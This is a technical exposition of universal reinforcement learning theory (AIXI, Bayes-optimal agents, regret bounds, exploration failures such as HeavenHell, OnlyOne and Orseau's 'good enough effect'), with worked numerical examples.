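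The extreme case is a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Hutter (2009) wrote that any child would soon predict the copied bits, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's predictor would. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane later showed that it does, provided its probabilities for the next bit are rescaled to add up to 1.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this learning can be slow. For some sequences, the error probabilities on the copied bits tend to zero but their sum is infinite, so the expected number of wrong guesses grows without bound. A computable environment produces such a sequence with probability zero, which is why Solomonoff's theorem still holds. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but the bound they prove grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. For classification rules that run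 within a fixed computable time limit, such as a suitable test for colour films, they prove a better bound, which is polynomial in the length of the rule's program and doesn't depend on the complexity of the films.

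## Why does acting cost more than predicting?

Unlike a predictor, an agent sees only what follows from the action it takes. Its actions can also have lasting effects. In Hutter's examples, a patient may die from the wrong treatment, and a single mistake can lose a chess game.

An agent therefore has two difficulties that a predictor does not. Its actions determine both what it learns and which rewards it can still reach. Hutter used two small classes of environments, HeavenHell and OnlyOne, to show how much each difficulty can hurt performance. Both classes appear in his 2000 report introducing AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

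### What AIXI learns about its own policy

The proof of the prediction bound carries over to agents almost unchanged. It begins with the same dominance property, now with the actions as conditions on both sides:

ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ)

Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in this proof because the remaining steps are unchanged. The total expected squared error of AIXI's forecasts is again at most K(μ)·ln 2, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. However, this total covers only the forecasts for actions the agent took.

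*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the result from single percepts to values. For any policy π and any environment μ in the class, as the agent follows π in μ and its history h grows,

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0 with probability 1

This is *on-policy convergence*, and its proof has two parts. First, dominance implies that the mixture's probabilities for the whole future, not just for the next percept, approach the true ones. Second, a normalised value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so a policy's values in two environments cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the probabilities the two environments assign to the same future event.

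AIXI eventually knows how much reward its own policy will bring, but not necessarily how much other policies would have brought. Another policy may have a higher value in μ but a lower value in ξ, and an agent that never follows that policy may never discover the mistake.

Suppose the safe lever gives a reward of 0.6, and the unknown lever gives 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad one. The agent gives the good world a weight of only 0.1 and discounts with γ = 0.9. If it tries the unknown lever, it gets a value of 1 in the good world. In the bad world it gets nothing once and 0.6 from then on, which is a value of 0.54. The weighted average is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.54 = 0.586, slightly less than the 0.6 from always pulling the safe lever.

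The agent therefore pulls the safe lever. This leaves the weight at 0.1, so it makes the same choice forever. In the good world it predicts all its own rewards perfectly, but it earns 0.6 per step while the informed agent earns 1.

### HeavenHell: one irreversible choice

HeavenHell has two actions, 0 and 1, and two environments, μ₀ and μ₁. In either environment, the agent's first action determines every reward it will ever get.

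| First action | Every reward in μ₀ | Every reward in μ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Over m steps, the informed agent earns m in either environment. An agent that does not know the environment must start with 0 or 1, and either choice earns nothing in one of the environments. If it tosses a fair coin, its expected loss is m/2 in each environment, and any other odds increase the expected loss in one of them.

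Both environments have very short programs whose length does not depend on the lifetime m, so a bound based on K(μ) alone would stay the same as m grew, while the actual loss grows with every step. A predictor that has to tell a sequence of zeros from a sequence of ones makes at most one wrong guess, for a loss of 1. The agent in HeavenHell learns just as fast, since the first reward reveals which environment it is in, but once it is in hell, no action can improve its rewards.

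If the two environments have equal prior weights, the Bayes-optimal agent's expected regret is m/2. With 100 steps ahead, it should give up as much as 50 in reward to learn in advance which environment it is in. In the earlier example, which also had equal weights and 100 pulls, the same information was worth only 0.3 because the agent could try the unknown lever and go back.

Hutter uses HeavenHell to show that a universal agent cannot reach the natural goal of being *self-optimizing* for the class of all computable environments. A policy is self-optimizing for a class if, in every environment of the class, its average reward per step approaches the informed agent's as the lifetime grows. No policy can do this in both μ₀ and μ₁, and the class of computable environments contains both. An agent could know which first action to take only through outside help or prior knowledge.

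### OnlyOne: feedback that reveals almost nothing

In OnlyOne, no mistake is permanent. The agent has N actions, and one of them earns a reward of 1 every time the agent takes it. The others earn 0. The class contains N environments, one for each action that could earn the reward.

An agent that does not know which of N actions is right can only try them one after another. Whatever order it chooses, there is an environment where the right action comes last and the agent fails N − 1 times. If it tries the actions in random order, it still fails (N − 1)/2 times on average.

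Hutter considers right actions that have no description much shorter than log₂ N bits. The environment's complexity K(μ) is then also log₂ N, up to a constant, so the number of failures is about 2^(K(μ)). With N = 2²⁰, an environment of about 20 bits can force 1,048,575 failures. A predictor in a 20-bit environment has a loss bound of 2 · ln 2 · 20, or about 28, if the informed predictor loses nothing. At 40 bits, the prediction bound doubles to about 55, while OnlyOne can force more than a trillion failures.

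The reason for the difference is how little the agent learns from a failure. A reward of 0 rules out one action and leaves all the others. When all 2²⁰ actions are equally likely, the first failure carries only about 0.0000014 bits of information. The same search would be easy with better feedback:

| What the agent learns from a wrong attempt | Candidates it can rule out | Most failures possible |
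|---|---|---|
| Only that the attempt was wrong | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| Whether the right action has a higher or lower number | At least half | 20 |
| Which action is right | All but one | 1 |

Unlike HeavenHell, OnlyOne causes only a finite loss. Once the agent finds the right action, it earns 1 on every step, and its average reward approaches the informed agent's. But it may not find that action soon enough to matter. An agent with 1,000 steps can test at most 1,000 actions, so it earns nothing in more than 99.9% of these environments. Hutter has in mind agents with action spaces as large as the set of video images, for which 2^(K(μ)) is far more steps than any lifetime allows.

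Hutter concludes that no useful bound for agents can depend on K(μ) alone, even for deterministic environments. Adding the informed agent's reward to the bound works for predictors but does not help here, because in both examples the informed agent earns the maximum at every step. He does not regard this as a weakness of AIXI in particular, since the same argument applies to every agent that starts without knowing the environment.

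### How an exponential bound can become useful

An exponential bound shrinks quickly if the agent learns about μ from something other than its failures. Suppose each action in OnlyOne has a 20-digit binary number, and a sign shows the first 17 digits of the correct action's number. Only eight actions remain possible, so the agent fails at most seven times instead of about a million.

Suppose a theorem limits an agent's total errors to about 2^(K(μ)). After some time, the history h may contain so much information about μ that a program that reads h needs only a few more bits to produce μ. Hutter argues that the limit on future errors should then be about 2^(K(μ | h)), which is small. The information can be in any form. Hutter applies a similar argument to supervised learning, where the agent learns from examples.

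Chernov and colleagues proved a result of this kind for prediction, with an extra term for the length of the history. The argument for agents has a gap, which Hutter acknowledged in 2009. Replacing K(μ) with K(μ | h) would be justified if the updated weight of every environment ν were about 2^(−K(ν | h)), but this is not true in general.

The earlier example of l zeros followed by ones forever shows why. After the zeros, K(ν | h) is close to zero for this environment, but its updated weight is only about 2^(−K(l)) because the zeros fit the simpler all-zeros environment equally well. Hutter suggests the property might hold if one groups together environments that are essentially the same.

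The argument also depends on the environment readily revealing the information. Without the sign, 1,000 failures in OnlyOne still leave 1,047,576 candidates, so the agent still lacks almost all of the 20 bits. In HeavenHell the agent gets the one bit it needs after a single step, but by then it is too late to use it.

### Counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward

Hutter also proposed a different way to keep score. At each step, take the history that AIXI has actually produced and ask what the informed agent would do from there. If AIXI chooses differently, that counts as one error. The score after n steps is the expected number of such errors:

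Dₙ = E[number of steps up to n at which AIXI's action differs from AIμ's on the same history]

A wrong first step in HeavenHell now counts as one error instead of m lost rewards. From then on, all actions are equally bad, so AIXI makes no further errors. Hutter considers this fairer, since the agent lacked the information to choose correctly.

The two measures can differ in either direction:

| Case | Regret after m steps | Suboptimal decisions |
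|---|---|---|
| HeavenHell, wrong first action | m | 1 |
| OnlyOne, right action tried last (m ≥ N) | N − 1 | N − 1 |
| Two levers in the good world, unknown one never tried | 0.4m | m |

Under the new count, the agent is excused for a mistake it cannot undo, but not for one it keeps making. In OnlyOne, every failed attempt still counts as an error because the informed agent would have chosen the right action from the same history. The agent that never tries the unknown lever makes an error at every step, even though it loses only 0.4 each time.

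Counting all errors equally can be misleading when two actions are almost equally good. Hutter therefore suggests weighting each error by the value at stake, so that choosing the slightly worse action hardly counts.

Hutter says that AIXI can *asymptotically learn* an environment if Dₙ/n tends to zero, meaning that errors become rare. HeavenHell and OnlyOne both meet this condition, even though they can cause huge losses. He claimed that AIXI could asymptotically learn every environment "of relevance", but he gave no proof and did not define relevance. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* includes a later proof that in some computable environments AIXI stops exploring too early and stays suboptimal.

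### Uniform and passive environments

For AIXI to choose as the informed agent does, its forecasts have to be accurate for the actions it rejects as well as for the one it takes. In some environments accuracy about one action guarantees accuracy about the others. Hutter calls an environment *uniform* if there is a constant c such that, for the action a and percept e that occur and for every alternative a′ and e′,

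|μ(e′ | h, a′) − ξ(e′ | h, a′)| ≤ c · |μ(e | h, a) − ξ(e | h, a)|

The right side tends to zero by the convergence result for actions taken, so the left side does too. Hutter states that the weighted errors become rare in uniform environments, provided the agent's horizon stays bounded.

Suppose an agent knows that one of two levers always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, but not which is which. Pulling either lever tells it about both, and the errors in its two forecasts are always equal, so this environment is uniform with c = 1. With the safe and unknown levers, suppose the agent is in the good world but gives that world a weight of 0.1. Its forecast for the safe lever has no error, while its forecast for the unknown lever is off by 0.9, so no constant c can satisfy the condition. Hutter acknowledges that some important environments are not uniform.

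*Passive* environments are even closer to prediction. The agent's actions affect its reward but not the underlying sequence of events. After a rainy day, for example, someone who knows the losses for umbrellas and sunglasses can work out the loss either choice would have brought. The agent therefore learns as much about the choice it rejected as about the one it made, and a predictor's loss bound applies.

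The agent does have to see the outcome, though. In OnlyOne, the right action also stays the same whatever the agent does, so the task amounts to predicting a sequence that repeats one hidden symbol. A wrong guess reveals the right symbol if there are only two, but if there are a million, it rules out just one of them unless the environment also shows the answer.

Even in passive environments, the guarantee depends on which environments the agent considers possible. An agent whose mixture contains only passive environments behaves exactly like Solomonoff's predictor and has the same bounds. AIXI's mixture also contains environments in which its guesses change what comes next, so the proof of those bounds does not apply to AIXI.

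For AIXI, Hutter could prove only a weaker result, for a version that maximises just its next reward while guessing the bits of a computable sequence. It makes at most about 2^(K(μ)) wrong guesses, because each is guaranteed to rule out only one of the programs no longer than the true one. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most K(μ). If the shortest program for the sequence is 20 bits long, the bounds are about a million errors for this version of AIXI and 20 for Solomonoff's predictor.

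Hutter suspected that AIXI does much better than this, since he could not construct a sequence on which its errors grew faster than linearly with K(μ). Whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's predictor does was still on his list of open problems in 2009.

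## When does the loss per step shrink to zero?

HeavenHell shows that no agent can approach the informed agent's reward per step in every computable environment, but an agent can do so throughout some narrower classes. Suppose again that the safe lever pays 0.6 and the unknown lever pays either 1 or 0. An agent that tries the unknown lever once and then stays with the better one loses at most 0.6 in total. Its loss per pull therefore shrinks towards zero in both worlds, which makes its policy self-optimizing for this class.

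The Bayes-optimal agent may behave differently, because it tries the lever only if its prior makes the trial worthwhile. Its loss per step still shrinks to zero. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments, so is the Bayes-optimal agent for that class. The theorem only requires that the class is finite or countable and contains the true environment, and that the prior gives every environment in the class positive weight.

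### A bound on the loss in each environment

The proof compares the Bayes-optimal agent AIξ with a rival policy π. Let R(π, ν) be the regret of π in environment ν over a lifetime of m steps, and let Δ be the rival's average regret under the prior:

Δ = Σ w(ν) · R(π, ν)

Then in every environment ν of the class,

R(AIξ, ν) ≤ Δ / w(ν)

The proof has three steps.

1. The product w(ν) · R(AIξ, ν) is one term in the expected regret of AIξ, which is a sum over all environments. No term is negative, so the single term is at most the whole sum.
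2. The Bayes-optimal agent has the lowest expected regret of any policy, so the whole sum is at most Δ.
3. Dividing by w(ν) gives the bound.

The rival only has to exist, because the Bayes-optimal agent never uses it. The bound holds for every possible rival, so the best one gives the tightest bound.

The factor 1/w(ν) allows large losses in environments the agent considers unlikely. Under the universal prior, it equals 2^(K(ν)), the same exponential factor as in OnlyOne.

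### A lever that the agent expects to fail

Suppose the agent gives the good world a prior weight of 0.01 and has 100 pulls. The rival tries the unknown lever on the first pull and then stays with the better lever. It loses nothing in the good world and 0.6 in the bad one, so Δ = 0.99 · 0.6 = 0.594. In the good world, the Bayes-optimal agent can therefore lose at most 0.594/0.01 = 59.4.

Never trying the lever has an expected regret of 0.01 · 0.4 · 100 = 0.4, which is less than 0.594. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls the safe lever 100 times and loses 40 if the world is good.

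With more pulls, the balance shifts. Never trying has an expected regret of 0.004m, which first exceeds 0.594 at m = 149.

| Pulls (m) | Optimal behaviour | Regret in the good world | Regret per pull | Bound per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never try the unknown lever | 40 | 0.4 | 0.594 |
| 148 | Never try the unknown lever | 59.2 | 0.4 | 0.401 |
| 149 | Try it on the first pull | 0 | 0 | 0.399 |
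| 1,000 | Try it on the first pull | 0 | 0 | 0.059 |

At 148 pulls, the agent's loss is almost equal to the bound. At 149, the bound per pull falls below 0.4, so the agent can no longer avoid the lever without violating the bound. In the bad world, the bound is 0.594/0.99 = 0.6, and the agent loses exactly 0.6 from 149 pulls on.

A smaller prior weight delays the change in behaviour. For a weight w, the agent tries the lever once m exceeds 1.5 · (1 − w)/w. If w is 2^(−20), that takes 1,572,863 pulls. An agent with one fewer pull would lose more than 629,000 in the good world. The loss per pull still tends to zero as m grows, but an agent with a realistic lifetime may never benefit.

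### From the bound to the limit

If the rival loses at most f(m) in every environment of the class, then Δ is also at most f(m). The Bayes-optimal agent then loses at most f(m)/w(μ) in the true environment μ, so its loss grows no faster than f(m).

Often the rival's loss per step tends to zero in every environment, but at different speeds. Hutter handles this case by splitting the class. For any small ε, finitely many environments carry all but ε of the prior weight. Once m is large enough, the rival loses less than ε per step in each of these. The remaining environments add at most ε to the average, because no agent can lose more than 1 per step. The rival's average loss per step, Δ/m, is then below 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, Δ/m tends to zero, and it still does when divided by the fixed number w(μ).

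This argument gives no speed of convergence. For every environment in an infinite class, there may be another in which the rival learns more slowly, so there may be no slowest case to set a common rate.

The result also compares agents with different lifetimes instead of following one agent as it ages. An agent with 100 pulls and a prior weight of 0.01 on the good world never improves. Only an agent that starts with a longer lifetime does better.

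### The discounted version

With discounting, a single agent can act forever, and the question becomes whether its value gap tends to zero. The same three steps work from any history h if the updated weights replace the prior ones:

value gap of AIξ in μ at h ≤ (1/w(μ | h)) · Σ w(ν | h) · (value gap of the rival in ν at h)

Hutter allows a new rival at every step. The rivals need not form one plan, because he uses each only for a comparison from the current history.

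The updated weight w(μ | h) changes with the data. If it sank towards zero, the factor 1/w(μ | h) would grow without limit and the bound would become useless. Hutter rules this out by showing that the expected inverse weight never increases. When percept e follows action a, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of μ by μ(e | h, a)/ξ(e | h, a), so it multiplies the inverse weight by ξ(e | h, a)/μ(e | h, a). Averaging this factor over percepts with their true probabilities cancels μ and leaves a sum of ξ-probabilities, which is at most 1.

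The commuter's first train ride shows the cancellation. Suppose the train really is good. Its weight starts at 0.5, so its inverse weight is 2.

| First train | True probability | New weight of the truth | Inverse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.125 | 8 |

The average inverse weight after the ride is 0.9 · 1.33 + 0.1 · 8 = 2, as before. Such sequences are called supermartingales, and a standard theorem shows that a nonnegative one converges to a finite number with probability 1. The weight of the truth can therefore fall for a while when the data are misleading, but with probability 1 it does not shrink to zero. For the same reason, the chance that the inverse weight ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%, so the commuter's weight on the good train has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 0.005.

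So if the rivals' value gaps tend to zero in every environment of the class, the Bayes-optimal agent's value gap in μ also tends to zero with probability 1.

### Which histories the rivals must handle

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that this version has confused many readers because the statement in Hutter's 2005 book does not specify which histories it means. The conclusion follows for the Bayes-optimal agent only if the rivals do well from the histories that this agent produces in the true environment, not just from their own.

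The agent with γ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 on the good world never tries the unknown lever, so its value gap in that world stays at 0.4 forever. But the policy that tries the lever on the first pull has a value gap of zero in both worlds from the second pull on. If the theorem's condition were about this policy's own histories, the theorem would be false.

A rival has no such advantage after a history of only safe pulls. Trying the lever immediately lowers its value in the bad world by 0.06, and never trying it lowers its value in the good world by 0.4. No sequence of rivals can bring both gaps to zero, so the condition fails and the theorem does not apply to this agent.

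### Ergodic Markov decision processes

Hutter applied the theorem to *Markov decision processes*, a standard class of environments in reinforcement learning. In these, the next observation depends only on the latest action and the latest observation, which is called the state. Hutter calls such a process *ergodic* if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. Many authors use a stronger definition, which requires every policy to do so.

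An agent in an ergodic process with finitely many states can always return to any state, so it can experiment without getting permanently stuck. Hutter's rival agent for a lifetime of m steps works in two phases.

1. For the first k steps, it acts at random and records how often each action leads from one state to another. Its estimates of these probabilities have errors of order 1/√k.
2. For the remaining steps, it follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. The errors then cost it about 1/√k per step.

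The random phase costs at most k in total, or k/m per step. A longer phase improves the estimates but takes up more of the lifetime. Leaving out constants, the costs for a lifetime of one million steps are:

| Random steps (k) | Cost of exploring, per step | Cost of estimation errors, per step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.103 |

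The two losses are equal when k = m^(2/3), and each is then m^(−1/3). The rival's loss per step is therefore of order m^(−1/3), and its total regret is of order m^(2/3).

The constant depends on the process and can be huge. With n states, Hutter's proof only guarantees that random actions reach a given state within n − 1 steps with a probability of at least (p/A)^(n−1), where A is the number of actions and p is the smallest nonzero transition probability. For 10 states, two actions and p = 0.5, this bound is 1 in 262,144.

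The theorem implies that the Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimizing for any countable class of ergodic processes, such as all those with rational probabilities. If the class is finite, the agent's loss per step also shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/3). The agent doesn't need random exploration or a separate exploration phase. A mixture of Markov decision processes is generally not itself a Markov decision process, so the agent's best action depends on its whole history, not just the latest state.

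Hutter writes that the theorem also applies to repeated games, prediction problems and some processes with hidden states. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) proves that a self-optimizing policy exists for any countable class of "value-stable" environments. Roughly, an agent in such an environment can return quickly to the best average reward after any series of mistakes. The theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimizing for it.

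### Why the horizon has to grow

For the discounted version, Hutter needs rivals that succeed from any history the Bayes-optimal agent has produced. He uses a rival that ignores the history, explores from scratch and then exploits what it has found. This works only if the exploration uses a vanishing share of the remaining discount weight.

| Current step | Share of the next 100 steps, weights 1/t² | Share of the next 100 steps, γ = 0.99 |
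|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 63% |

With weights 1/t², the effective horizon grows with age, so any fixed period of exploration eventually becomes negligible by comparison. The rival can even explore for increasingly long periods, provided they grow more slowly than the horizon. Hutter's condition is that the ratio of successive discount weights tends to 1. Under geometric discounting this ratio is always γ < 1, and a given period of exploration takes up the same share of the horizon for an old agent as for a young one.

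The two levers form an ergodic process with a single state, and the Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 never tries the unknown lever. The Bayes-optimal agent can therefore fail under geometric discounting even in an ergodic process. With weights 1/t² and the same prior, it tries the unknown lever at step 26. Postponing the trial from step T to step T + 1 loses an expected 0.04/T² in the good world and saves 0.54 · (1/T² − 1/(T + 1)²) in the bad one. The saving is larger than the loss up to T = 25 and smaller from T = 26 on.

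### Other rates under other assumptions

The rate m^(−1/3) comes from one simple rival, and later work has produced faster rates and results for other settings. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) covers any finite class of environments, including ones with traps. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) covers processes in which some policy leads from any state to any other in a finite expected time. For finitely many states, this condition is equivalent to Hutter's definition of ergodic. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) covers Bayes-optimal agents whose actions have no lasting effects on the environment.

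| | Lattimore and colleagues | Boone | Fudenberg and He |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | N arbitrary environments | Communicating processes with known, finite sets of states and actions; rewards are 0 or 1 | Repeated choices with finitely many actions and outcomes |
| Discounting | Geometric, fixed γ | None | Geometric, γ tends to 1 |
| Agent | Special algorithm | Special algorithm | Bayes-optimal agent |
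| Quantity | Number of steps with a value gap above ε | Regret after m steps | Discounted regret, averaged over the agent's beliefs |
| Order of the bound | N/(ε²(1 − γ)), times logarithms | log m | (1/(1 − γ))^(2/3) |

These bounds measure different quantities, so the smallest formula is not necessarily the strongest result.

### Finite classes of arbitrary environments

In an arbitrary environment no history repeats, so an agent cannot estimate probabilities by counting how often an action leads to a result. MERL, the algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues, compares total rewards instead. It keeps a list of plausible environments and finds the policy whose value differs most between two of them. If the difference is large enough to matter, it follows that policy for one effective horizon and checks the reward against both predictions. It discards an environment once its predictions have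 been too far off in total. If the largest difference is too small to matter, it follows the optimal policy for one of the plausible environments.

With high probability, the value gap exceeds ε on at most about N/(ε²(1 − γ)) steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The published formula has (1 − γ)³ in place of 1 − γ because its values are not normalised by the factor 1 − γ. For N = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the expression equals ten million, and the constants in the proof multiply this by more than 65,000.

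Unlike Hutter's theorem, this result holds for a fixed γ. MERL would pull the unknown lever for at least a whole horizon, even if a Bayes-optimal agent with the same γ would never pull it. In the bad world, MERL would get lower rewards as a result.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that the dependence on N is unavoidable in general, except for logarithmic factors. In their example, one of N actions is slightly better than the rest, and an agent has to test them all. For an infinite class, they replace N with the number of groups of similar environments needed to cover the class. If no finite number of groups is enough, there may be no bound that holds for the whole class. In more structured classes, their bound can be much larger than necessary. For Markov decision processes, it grows exponentially with the number of states, although specialised algorithms achieve at most quadratic growth.

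When there are traps, as in HeavenHell, a bound on the number of suboptimal steps is a poor guide to regret. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some classes of environments, an agent minimises this number by jumping straight into a trap. They consider this a failure of the criterion, since jumping into a trap is bad by any realistic measure.

### Logarithmic regret

Boone proves that an algorithm can achieve regret of

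c(μ) · log m + smaller terms

in every communicating process μ that meets the assumptions above, provided the agent's uncertainty about each action in each state is separate from its uncertainty about the others. After a million steps, log m is only about 14, while m^(2/3) is 10,000.

*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that no consistent algorithm can have a smaller constant than c(μ). An algorithm is consistent if its regret grows more slowly than any power of m in every process of the class. This excludes, for example, an agent that always pulls the same lever and happens to be right.

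The logarithm comes from the evidence that such an agent must collect. Some alternative processes behave exactly like μ as long as the agent follows an optimal policy for μ, but they have different optimal policies. To rule them out, the agent has to take actions that are suboptimal in μ, and it needs about log m units of evidence against each alternative. The constant c(μ) is the least reward the agent must lose to gain one unit of evidence against every one of them.

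This quantity can change abruptly. In one of Boone's two-state examples it is about 1.09. A change of size θ leaves the process almost indistinguishable from the original but raises the quantity to about 1/(2θ), or 500 for θ = 0.001. The formula therefore describes the very long run in one fixed process and doesn't give a single bound that holds for all processes at a given m. The algorithm also assumes that certain computations use no resources, although some are intractable in general.

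Boone's algorithm can serve as the rival in Hutter's inequality, even though it is not Bayes-optimal. Over a finite class of such processes, its average regret is of order log m. The Bayes-optimal agent with lifetime m therefore also has regret of order log m, with the extra factor 1/w(μ). This improves its guaranteed loss per step from m^(−1/3) to (log m)/m.

### Patient agents and continuous priors

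Under geometric discounting, an agent with a larger γ has a longer horizon. The agent with a weight of 0.1 on the good world starts trying the unknown lever when γ exceeds 0.926. Fudenberg and He study what happens in general as γ approaches 1.

Let H = 1/(1 − γ). The rival policy plays every action about H^(2/3) times and then sticks to the one with the highest average payoff. As in Hutter's proof, this makes the losses from exploration and from estimation errors the same order. Averaged over its beliefs, the Bayes-optimal agent's total discounted regret is no larger than the rival's, so it is at most of order H^(2/3), or H^(−1/3) per step.

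Turning this average into a guarantee for the true environment is harder here because the agent's beliefs are spread over a continuum of possible probabilities. Each exact value has a prior weight of zero, so Hutter's factor 1/w(μ) is infinite. Fudenberg and He instead use the weight of a small neighbourhood of the truth and show that, with high probability, it never falls below a fixed positive level. Their theorem states that the normalised regret tends to zero uniformly, meaning that its largest value across the possible environments tends to zero. The theorem gives no sharp rate.

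A uniform result is useful when the environment changes with the agents' patience. In one example, many commuters choose between a road with a known delay of 1/2 and a road whose delay is 1 with probability equal to the share of commuters who use it. All of them start by believing that this probability is about 3/4. If γ is below 1/3, they all avoid the uncertain road forever, although it is empty and has no delay. As the commuters become more patient and γ approaches 1, half of them use it, and its expected delay rises to 1/2.

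The theorem also requires the prior's density to lie between two positive multiples of a product of Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions over unknown probabilities. Giving some weight to every neighbourhood is not enough. In a counterexample, action A always gives a reward of 1/2 and action B always gives 1. The agent assigns a prior weight of 0.9 to the single possibility that A always gives 1/2 and B always gives 0, and spreads the rest over all other possibilities.

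This agent chooses A forever, for every γ. Any payoff from A other than 1/2 would refute its pessimistic hypothesis, so it prefers to wait for such a payoff before risking B. But A always yields 1/2, and each time it does, the agent becomes more confident that B is worthless. This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, because the true environment has a prior weight of zero.

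## Does AIXI learn to act optimally in every computable environment?

Even where AIXI cannot match the informed agent's total reward, as in HeavenHell, it could still learn to act well from wherever it ends up. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) describes such a conjecture from Hutter's book on AIXI, that in every computable environment AIXI's value gap tends to zero on average over time.

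Laurent Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), proved that AIXI can fail to learn to act optimally. The proof covers agents with an infinite horizon and any *static* prior, one that the agent fixes at the start and then changes only by Bayes' rule. Hutter, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in the *Editors' Introduction* to the conference volume, explain that in some environments the probability that AIXI makes a wrong decision, meaning one that differs from the informed agent's, does not tend to zero. They conclude that this standard is too strong. Orseau (2013) published an extended version, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*.

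### How a Bayesian agent stops exploring

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either always gives 0, or gives 0 before some step i (counting from 0) and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior weight of 1/2 to the first possibility and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to a change at step i, and it discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9.

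Action 1 is worth trying at step 0. Trying it once and going back to action 0 if it fails has a value of 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875, while never trying it has a value of 0.5.

A failed trial at step s rules out every environment in which action 1 would already have produced a reward. The probability that it will ever produce one is then 1/(s + 3). Another trial has a value of at most 1 if action 1 will eventually produce a reward, and at most 0.45 if it never will.

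| Latest failed trial (s) | Probability that action 1 ever pays | Upper limit on the value of another trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.633 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.474 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.455 |

After a failure at step 9 or later, another trial is always worth less than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent never tries action 1 again. It makes at most ten failed trials. If action 1 starts to give reward after the last of them, the agent never observes this, and its value gap is 0.5 from then on.

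The agent stops exploring because a failed trial always loses about the same amount of reward, while the chance of a benefit keeps shrinking. The prior weights of all possible changes add up to a finite number, so little weight remains for changes that come very late.

### Orseau's refutation

AIXI's mixture contains far more environments than this example, and some of them may keep giving it new reasons to explore. The proof of Orseau's theorem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by making the agent lose more and more reward when it explores.

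In the environment μ, the agent starts at home and has two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1/2, while leaving starts a trip during which the agent receives no reward. If the agent leaves at step t, the trip lasts until at most 1/t of the discount weight remains. For γ = 0.9, that takes 44 steps if it leaves at step 100 and 132 steps if it leaves at step one million. The value of leaving at step t is therefore at most 1/t.

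The proof that AIXI eventually stops leaving has four steps.

1. The environment μ is deterministic and true, so its predictions never fail. Its weight in the mixture never falls below its prior weight w(μ).
2. Staying at home forever has a value of 1/2 in μ and at least 0 in every other environment. Whenever AIXI is at home, the best value in the mixture is therefore at least w(μ)/2.
3. Suppose AIXI left home infinitely often. Its true value at those moments would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's forecast of its own value would tend to zero at those moments too.
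4. This contradicts step 2, because AIXI's forecast is the best value in the mixture. So AIXI leaves home only finitely often, and never again after some step t₀.

For example, if w(μ) is 2^(−10), AIXI's expected value at home is always at least 1/2048. From step 2,049 on, the true value of leaving is less than 1/2048. AIXI may overestimate the value of leaving for a while longer, but not forever.

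Let ν be an environment that behaves like μ up to step t₀, after which leaving always gives a reward of 1. A program for ν can be built from the program for μ and the number t₀, so ν is computable and has positive prior weight. AIXI receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it makes the same choices and stays at home. It receives a reward of 1/2 per step, while the informed agent receives 1. The value gap is 1/2 at every step after t₀, and its running average also tends to 1/2.

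Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". *AIXIjs* explains that the agent eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and that the expected reward does not justify more exploration. Genewein and colleagues likewise write that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. In ν, though, AIXI becomes certain only about the reward for staying.

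Changing the universal prior or giving AIXI a longer horizon doesn't solve the problem. Another prior may lead AIXI to explore for longer, but then there is another ν in which the change comes later. With a longer horizon, the trips in μ are longer too. The construction only requires computable discount weights, since otherwise μ might not be computable.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

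Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could succeed where AIXI fails. They defined two standards, both of which use gap(t), the value gap of policy π in environment μ just before step t, given the history π has produced.

The policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if, in every μ of the class,

gap(t) → 0 as t → ∞

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every μ of the class,

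(1/n) · [gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(n)] → 0 as n → ∞

Lattimore and Hutter consider deterministic environments. When chance plays a role, Cohen and colleagues require the convergence to happen with probability 1.

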